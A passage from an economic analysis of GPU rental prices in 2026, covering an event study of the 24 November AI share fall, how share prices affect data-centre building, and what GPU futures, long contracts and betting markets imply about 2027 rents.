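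That seems right, and it fits voters' support for limits on data centres. If investors had mainly feared a lack of demand for AI, the companies selling it should have fallen further, although the cloud companies' large older businesses would limit such a fall. Rents for the B200 and H200 were at or near their peaks that week, so a surplus of GPUs is an unlikely cause.

| Period | GPU rents | Shares |
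|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | H100 falling slowly | Nvidia −17% |
| Spring 2026 | Rising | CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN near recent lows |
| June 2026 | B200 −31% in three weeks | Caterpillar at a record on 30 June |
| Late June to mid-November 2026 | B200 doubled by October | Caterpillar −44% |
| Month to 6 November 2026 | B200 reached a record | CoreWeave and Nebius about −50% |
| 24 November 2026 | B300, B200 and H200 below their peaks | Nvidia −6%, CoreWeave and Nebius −11% |

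### What happened on 24 November?

On 24 November, rents and shares finally seemed to move together. SemiAnalysis told clients that day about a cooldown in GPU prices, and AI shares fell. The Information, quoted by Parekh, linked the two and described growing worry about a chip glut.

Economists test such claims with an event study. They first estimate how a share normally moves with the market, using data from earlier months. They then calculate

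abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

where β is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and α is its usual drift.

On 24 November the S&P 500 fell 0.5% and Nvidia fell 5.86%. If Nvidia's α is zero and its β is 1.8, the market's fall accounts for 0.9 percentage points of Nvidia's, and the remaining 5 or so are abnormal.

Whether a 5-point fall is unusual depends on how much Nvidia's abnormal returns usually vary, and that estimate depends on the period used. If the standard deviation is 2 points, as it might be in a calm spring, a fall of 5 is rare and something important probably happened. But Nvidia had fallen 7.5% on 5 November and risen 31% on the 23rd. If the standard deviation estimated from that month is 8 points, a fall of 5 is ordinary.

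#### Nvidia's chief executive

Other news makes the test much harder. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after revelations about extramarital relationships, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. Hong (2026), in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*, reports that Nvidia's market value rose from roughly $3 trillion to $4 trillion that day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Surges 31% as Jensen Huang Returns as CEO on November 23* (2026) lists gains of 22.4% for CoreWeave and 23.5% for IREN.

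CoreWeave's 11% fall the next day therefore left it about 9% above its price two trading days earlier, and Nvidia was still up 23%. Some investors simply sold after a huge rise, according to Gene Goldman of the wealth manager Cetera. His comment appears in 财联社's *美股收盘：三大股指涨跌不一，英伟达跌近6%，Anthropic跌破发行价* (2026), a report on that day's trading that doesn't mention GPU rents.

Even the date of the resignation is disputed. Hong puts it on 12 November, while *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (Deutscher, 2026) puts it on the 17th. The 12th must be right, because Nvidia's chairman told investors on the 17th that the board had already accepted the resignation. An event study that used the 17th would measure the reaction to Nvidia's quarterly results instead.

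Nvidia's shares were still down 14% after Huang returned. They closed at $173.73 the day before he resigned, according to Deutscher, and at about $149 on 25 November. If his return had completely undone the damage from his resignation, the remaining loss would be due to other news. Some of it probably reflects the investigations into Nvidia, which were still going on.

#### Safety, interest rates and company results

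财联社 also cites a report that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees thought their strongest unreleased models were unsafe to release. Anthropic's shares, which had been listed the week before, fell 6.5%. If investors had mainly been reacting to a larger supply of GPUs, Anthropic should have gained from cheaper compute. Its fall fits the safety news better, but would also fit weaker demand for AI.

Higher interest rates reduce the value of future income, and traders expected a rise in December. In the example of the neocloud with ten years of income, raising the required return from 10% to 10.25% lowers the value of the business by 1% and the value of its shares by about 4%. But on 19 November, The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower* (2026) had already put the chance of a December rise at 94%, so most of the effect was in share prices before the 24th.

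Company results made the share price falls even harder to interpret. Hewlett Packard Enterprise fell 16% because investors feared that expensive parts would reduce its profits. The chip maker Analog Devices fell 17% despite better results than analysts expected. Texas Instruments lost 11%, as much as CoreWeave, but its chips go mostly into cars and industrial equipment, so worry about GPU rents is unlikely to explain a fall that large.

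A general economic scare probably didn't cause the fall in AI stocks, because much of the rest of the market rose (Choe, 2026, *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market*). Microsoft gained 0.7%, and Amazon lost only 1.2%.

The neoclouds fell 11%, about twice as far as Nvidia. Lower rents would explain the difference, but the neoclouds had also moved about twice as far as Nvidia on 17 November, when the news was about Nvidia's results and its plans for financing. Their larger fall may just be what happens to indebted companies on a bad day for AI shares. The report on rents probably contributed, but the share prices don't show how much.

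#### Expectations and too few events

Share prices react only to what investors didn't already expect. By 24 November the B300's rent had been falling for more than a month on Ornn's index, so part of SemiAnalysis's report wasn't new. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026) reports that the shares lost a quarter of their value in a month when Nvidia announced 103% revenue growth. Similarly, investors had already expected rapid growth, and they were now less sure about the years after it.

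A fall in shares is also too easy to explain afterwards. The Information blamed worries about a surplus, which would make rents fall. Less than a week later, Phillips attributed the swings in AI shares partly to rents that were too high compared with the price of tokens. If high rents and falling rents can both explain a fall in AI shares, the fall alone is little evidence for either.

Compute prices have moved sharply only a few times, and studying ten neoclouds on one day doesn't provide ten separate tests, because the same news moves them all. A better study would take every large weekly change in Ornn's index and compare the shares of neoclouds on short contracts with those of neoclouds on long ones. News about Huang, interest rates or elections affects both groups, so much of its effect would cancel out. If rents affect share prices, the shares of companies on short contracts should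 move further in the same direction as rents. The two groups would need similar debts, or the study would partly measure investors' fears about credit.

Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, already make a similar distinction. According to S3 Partners figures cited by 财联社, they had about $11 billion of bets against neoclouds in late November, including $3.6 billion against CoreWeave. Most of the bets they had added since the end of August were against smaller companies. Smaller neoclouds usually have weaker customers and more expensive loans, so this pattern would fit short sellers worrying about which companies can survive a fall in rents or a shortage of credit.

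### How lower share prices affect building

A fall in share prices can reduce how much companies build, even if the investors who sold were wrong. Suppose a neocloud worth $20 billion raises $2 billion by selling new shares equal to a tenth of its value. If lenders cover 75% of the cost of GPUs, it can buy $8 billion of them, or about 114,000 at $70,000 each. If its share price halves, selling the same number of shares lets it buy only about 57,000. If lenders also cover a smaller percentage of the cost, it can buy even fewer.

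Hyperscalers are less exposed because they earn a lot from other businesses, but their spending has outgrown their income. Dziurko reports that Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more than it took in during the third quarter, and Amazon $42.4 billion more over 12 months. Amazon still expected to invest about $220 billion in 2026. Such companies need outside money too, and their shareholders may tell them to spend more slowly.

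Lower share prices take time to reduce GPU supply, because companies usually finish the projects they have started. Dell had $132.3 billion of unfilled orders for AI servers in November, about six times what it sold in the latest quarter. Alex Cordovil of the research firm Dell'Oro expects existing orders to keep data-centre suppliers' revenue growing into 2027. Lower share prices in November 2026 would therefore reduce the capacity opening in 2028 more than the capacity due in early 2027.

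#### A forecast that prevents itself

Less building can prevent the glut that investors fear. In the earlier example for 2027, rents fall by about 43% if demand doubles, capacity grows 2.6-fold and ε is 0.5. If frightened investors hold capacity growth to 2.1-fold, rents fall only 9%. Neoclouds that already own GPUs do much better in the second case because investors refused to fund more GPUs.

For chip makers, by contrast, investors' expectations can be self-fulfilling. When investors sell Nvidia's shares because they expect fewer orders, neoclouds find it harder to raise money and order fewer chips. The same fall in share prices can therefore prevent a collapse in rents while reducing chip sales.

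The smaller buildout might not rescue neoclouds either, since AI labs also depend on investors. If the labs raise less money and demand grows only 1.6-fold, the rent still falls 42%. A fall in share prices prevents a glut if it cuts supply more than demand, and brings on a slump if it cuts demand more.

The process works in the other direction during a boom. SemiAnalysis described neoclouds rushing to secure hardware in the spring before it became more expensive, which worsened the shortage and pushed prices up again. Higher share prices would have let them order more.

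AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang's stunning Nvidia return sparks relief for battered AI trade* (2026) reports that President Trump said the market's reaction to Huang's resignation "probably" influenced his decision to push for Huang's return, though he gave more weight to the long-term benefit of having Huang at Nvidia.

#### What slower building could mean for AI progress

If compute grows 2.6-fold a year, it takes about 2.4 years to grow tenfold. At 2.1-fold a year, it takes 3.1 years. That slowdown would delay any AI system that needs ten times today's compute by about eight months, if nothing else changed.

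The real delay would probably be shorter. Researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, and a lab that is short of compute can protect its research by limiting what customers use. But a lab that badly needs revenue might give its GPUs to paying customers instead, which would slow research more than one would expect from the total amount of compute.

The delay also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If rapid building in 2027 would have led to bankruptcies and frightened lenders away for years, slower building could leave the labs with more compute in 2030.

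## What do futures and advance bookings say about rents in 2027?

Long-term contracts and advance offers in late 2026 suggested that GPU rents would be lower in 2027 but still well above what a new chip must earn to pay for itself. Futures should give better evidence, but CME Group, which runs the largest US futures exchanges, had not been able to open trading in them by early December. The other market prices come from small betting sites.

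### What a GPU future is

A futures contract sets a price today for a later date. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) describes one future on the H100 and one on the B200. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, about a month's use of one GPU, and buyers can choose any of the next 36 months. The two sides settle the difference between the agreed price and Silicon Data's rental index in cash, so a one-cent change in the hourly rent is worth $7.30 per contract.

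Suppose an AI lab needs 1,000 B200s in June 2027 and buys 1,000 contracts at $7 an hour. If the index is $9 in June, the lab gains $1.46 million on its contracts, which makes up for the higher rent. If the index is $4, the lab loses $2.19 million on its contracts but saves the same amount on rent. Either way, it pays a net total of about $5.1 million. A neocloud that sells the contracts gets the same certainty about its income.

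That certainty could make borrowing cheaper. Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, argues that such contracts would reduce the cost of capital (Kutler (2026), in *Can’t Get Enough ‘Compute’?*). He has an interest in the contracts because DRW backs Silicon Data (CME Group (2026)), but his argument is plausible. A B200 can pay for itself in three years if it rents for $4.13 an hour 85% of the time. A neocloud that sold 36 months of futures at that price would be protected against falling rents but not against idle machines.

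Selling futures also creates a new risk, because exchanges make sellers cover their losses every day. The B200's spot rent rose by $6.46 an hour between early March and 20 October. If the futures for all 36 months had risen by only a quarter of that, a neocloud that had sold them would have needed about $42,000 in cash per GPU. It would earn the money back through higher rents over three years, but a company that had already borrowed most of the cost of its chips might run out of cash before then.

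### Can anyone trade them yet?

CME announced its contracts in May 2026 and later set 5 October as the first day of trading. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures, then opened a 60-day consultation in August. *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* (Campbell, September 2026) reported that CME wouldn't have approval in time. *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reported that the regulator had received more than 100 responses by late October.

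金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in November that the CFTC would extend its review of CME's contracts by at least 60 more days. Trading is therefore unlikely to begin before early 2027, and the contracts have no prices or volume yet.

Nodal Exchange, best known for electricity futures, announced a rival plan with Compute Desk on 3 September. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes cash-settled contracts on Hopper and Blackwell chips. These contracts don't appear to be trading either.

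| Venue | Index | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CME | Silicon Data | H100, B200 | Awaiting approval |
| Nodal Exchange | Compute Desk | Hopper and Blackwell | Announced in September |
| ICE | Ornn | Planned contracts on Ornn's GPU indices | Announced in May |
| Kalshi | Ornn | Five chips in August | Yes/no bets, not futures |
| Polymarket | Ornn | Three chips in July | Yes/no bets, not futures |

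American exchanges may list only contracts that are hard to manipulate. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) notes that companies negotiate most GPU rents privately and that a few large firms may have a lot of power over prices. Manipulation is a reasonable worry, because a trader who had bought 10,000 CME contracts would gain $730,000 if the index rose by ten cents, and a provider can raise an advertised price without renting out any GPUs at that price.

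### Why a GPU-hour is like electricity

Today's price limits the futures price of goods that people can store. If gold costs $4,000 an ounce and interest is 5%, a one-year future can't rise far above $4,200, because traders would buy gold now, store it and sell it through the future for a safe profit.

Nobody can store a GPU-hour. Customers can postpone some work, such as a training run, until rents are lower, but that links one month's rent to the next only loosely. Electricity has the same problem, and its futures price is best understood as

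futures price = expected spot price + payment for risk

The payment can be positive or negative. The economists Hendrik Bessembinder and Michael Lemmon modelled it for electricity in 2002, and Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, proposes using their model for AI. In simplified form,

payment for risk = −a × variance + b × skewness

where a and b are positive numbers. Variance measures how much the spot price moves around. It lowers the futures price, roughly because producers will accept less in return for a certain income. Skewness measures how lopsided the movements are. If prices sometimes jump far above normal but rarely fall as far below it, buyers will pay extra for protection.

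Both forces could be strong for GPUs. Neoclouds with large debts need reliable income, while their customers have seen the H200's rent rise 29% overnight. Nobody has enough data to tell which would matter more.

Suppose traders expect the B200 to rent for $7 in June 2027, and owners will accept $6.30 to guarantee their rent in advance. The futures price would then be 29% below the early December rent of $8.92. Of that $2.62 difference, $1.92 would be the expected fall in rent, and 70 cents would compensate buyers for taking on the risk. Even $6.30 is more than twice the B200's full cost of $2.83, so a futures price below today's rent may by itself mean only that traders expect the shortage to ease, not that they expect a glut.

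### What long contracts imply

A long rental contract already fixes future rents, so it contains some of the same information as a future. Take Nishball and colleagues' July figures for the GB300, $6.75 an hour in the first year of a series of one-year rentals and about $4.00 throughout a six-year contract. For the six-year contract to bring in the same total, rents in years two to six would have to average

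(6 × $4.00 − $6.75) ÷ 5 = $3.45

That is about half the first-year rent, or slightly less after allowing for interest. Part of the discount compensates for risk, but the July contracts show that rents for later years can be far below current rents even during a severe shortage.

Silicon Data's figures for the B200, whose rent rose 22% on 12-month contracts and 14% on 24-month contracts between May and November, allow a similar calculation for the period from late 2027. Suppose both rents were $5 in May. They would then be $6.10 and $5.70 in November, and the second year of the longer contract would be worth

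2 × $5.70 − $6.10 = $5.30

So the rent for a B200 rose 22% for the first year, but only 6% for the second, which starts in November 2027. (If the two contracts' rents had initially differed by 10%, the second figure would be between roughly 4% and 7%.) That fits customers expecting the shortage to ease within about a year.

### What the offers for early 2027 imply

SpaceX was asking $5 an hour for the H200s that Anthropic was giving up in early 2027, which was 23% below Ornn's index. If an ageing chip's rent falls by 28% a year, two or three months of ageing would account for 5 to 8 percentage points of the difference. The rest could be a bulk discount or an expected fall in the market. The final rent could also be lower than the asking price.

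The timing of the GB300 clusters makes them more informative. In spring 2026 customers were booking new capacity months ahead, but in early December they could still reserve 20,000 GB300s for February. Most rental markets normally have unbooked capacity two months before opening, but for GPUs this would have been very unusual in April.

Nebius's managers said in the autumn that they could sell all of its 2027 capacity immediately. They may still have been right at the time, since rents on long contracts for the newest chips didn't start to fall until November. Their claim was also about Nebius's own sites and contract terms, which a customer might prefer to the clusters on offer in December.

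These offers suggest that customers will have more choice early in 2027, and that a company planning to earn October's spot rents all year would probably earn less than it planned. None of them comes close to showing that new chips will fail to cover their full cost in 2027.

### What the betting markets expect

On Kalshi and Polymarket, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if a rent ends up above a certain level and nothing otherwise. *Kalshi's CEO is racing to build a futures market* (Roberts, 2026) gives the example of a bet that the H200's average rent in August would be above $5. The contract cost 30 cents on 6 August, so traders put the chance at about 30%.

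On 5 December, Macro Markets, a site that shows Polymarket's odds, listed prices for bets on the H200's average rent that month. The differences between these prices give the chance that the rent will fall in each range.

| Average H200 rent in December 2026 | Implied chance |
|---|---|
| Up to $5.50 | 9.5% |
| $5.50 to $6.00 | 24% |
| $6.00 to $6.50 | 34% |
| $6.50 to $7.00 | 15% |
| Above $7.00 | 17.5% |

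The middle estimate is about $6.27, 4% below the $6.53 on Ornn's index in late November. Traders put the chance of an average of $5 or less at about 1%. SpaceX was offering H200s at $5 a few weeks later. Traders didn't expect a collapse in December, but these odds don't cover 2027.

Kalshi's forward curves, which show the expected rent for each future date, covered a period further ahead. Kalshi calculated them from bets on weekly and monthly rents. Markets Media's *Kalshi Offers Compute Forward Curves* (2026) reports that Kalshi launched the curves in July for the B200, H200 and A100. According to Roberts, they showed rents staying fairly constant for up to a year. The B200's rent has since risen from about $7.09 on 20 July to $8.92, so a forecast based on a flat curve would have been a fifth too low within five months.

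In September the Trump administration ordered Kalshi to scrap its AI price tracker, citing national security (Albergotti and Hoffman, *Trump administration orders Kalshi to scrap AI price tracker*, 2026). The curves may no longer be available as a result, and the July versions are too old to be much use for 2027.

#### Do these bets predict anything?

The early prices were based on very little trading. Roberts cites the research firm Allium, which counted $4.4 million of trading in Kalshi's GPU markets up to 27 July and $285,000 on Polymarket. Renting 1,000 B200s for a month at $8.92 an hour each costs $6.5 million, more than both combined. Trading has since grown. The December H200 bets alone had attracted about $1.8 million on Polymarket by 5 December.

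Allium researchers Denk and Shehdula tested whether traders were predicting rents or mainly following them. They found that two days before a contract closed, its price typically implied a rent about 10% away from the final figure. An error that large is understandable if the contract depended on a single day's rent, which can jump, but it would be very poor for a monthly average, because by then traders already know almost all the daily rents in the average. The trading platform Webull cautioned in August that six settled contracts were too few to judge Kalshi's forecasts.

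H100 prices also suggest that traders follow the market. Dune reported that Kalshi's implied rent had reached about $2.75 by mid-August, close to the $2.69 on Ornn's index earlier that month. A price that stays this close to the current rent adds little information about future rents.

### What would still be wrong with futures prices?

CFTC approval would not immediately make CME's prices reliable. Xing lists the economist Deborah Black's five conditions for a successful futures contract. The price must vary enough, the spot market must be large, the product must be standardised, companies must want protection, and they must have no other good way to get it. GPU rents easily meet the first condition. But the spot market is small compared with long contracts, which also protect customers against rising rents. Labs with five-year contracts may have little reason to buy futures, and thin trading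 would make prices prone to large swings.

Another problem is that the indices disagree. In early December, B200 prices on four of them ranged from $6.62 to $8.92. Two otherwise identical futures contracts, one on the lowest index and one on the highest, would settle $1,679 apart. Oil traders faced a similar problem and took years to agree on benchmarks such as Brent, Roberts notes, while a planned future on California almonds failed partly because the industry couldn't agree on a standard.

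A future also may not track the rent a company actually pays. CME's contracts track on-demand rents, according to Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*. Between October 2025 and March 2026, a start-up that had hedged with a future on SemiAnalysis's composite H100 index would have lost about $29 per contract, while its new one-year lease cost about $475 a month more per GPU.

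Chips get older while the contracts run, which lowers their rent. If rent falls at the normal rate of 28% a year, a B200 that rents for $8.92 today would rent for about $3.33 in three years. A December 2029 future at that price would be 63% below the current rent, but it wouldn't imply a glut.

One solution is to base contracts on a standard unit of computing instead of a particular chip. Li and colleagues describe a unit from CME and Silicon Data equal to one hour of H100 work at a set numerical precision, with fixed conversion rates for other chips. But a B200's advantage over an H100 depends heavily on the job, so no fixed rate would suit everyone. Bulusu (2026) reports in *Kalshi backs tailored compute derivatives over universal units* that Kalshi prefers a separate contract for each chip. CME's final contracts are also for specific chips.

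Separate contracts are easier to understand but give less information about overbuilding several years ahead. Companies ordering GPUs in 2029 will buy later generations than the B200, and the return on those orders will depend on rents for chips that have no futures contract yet.
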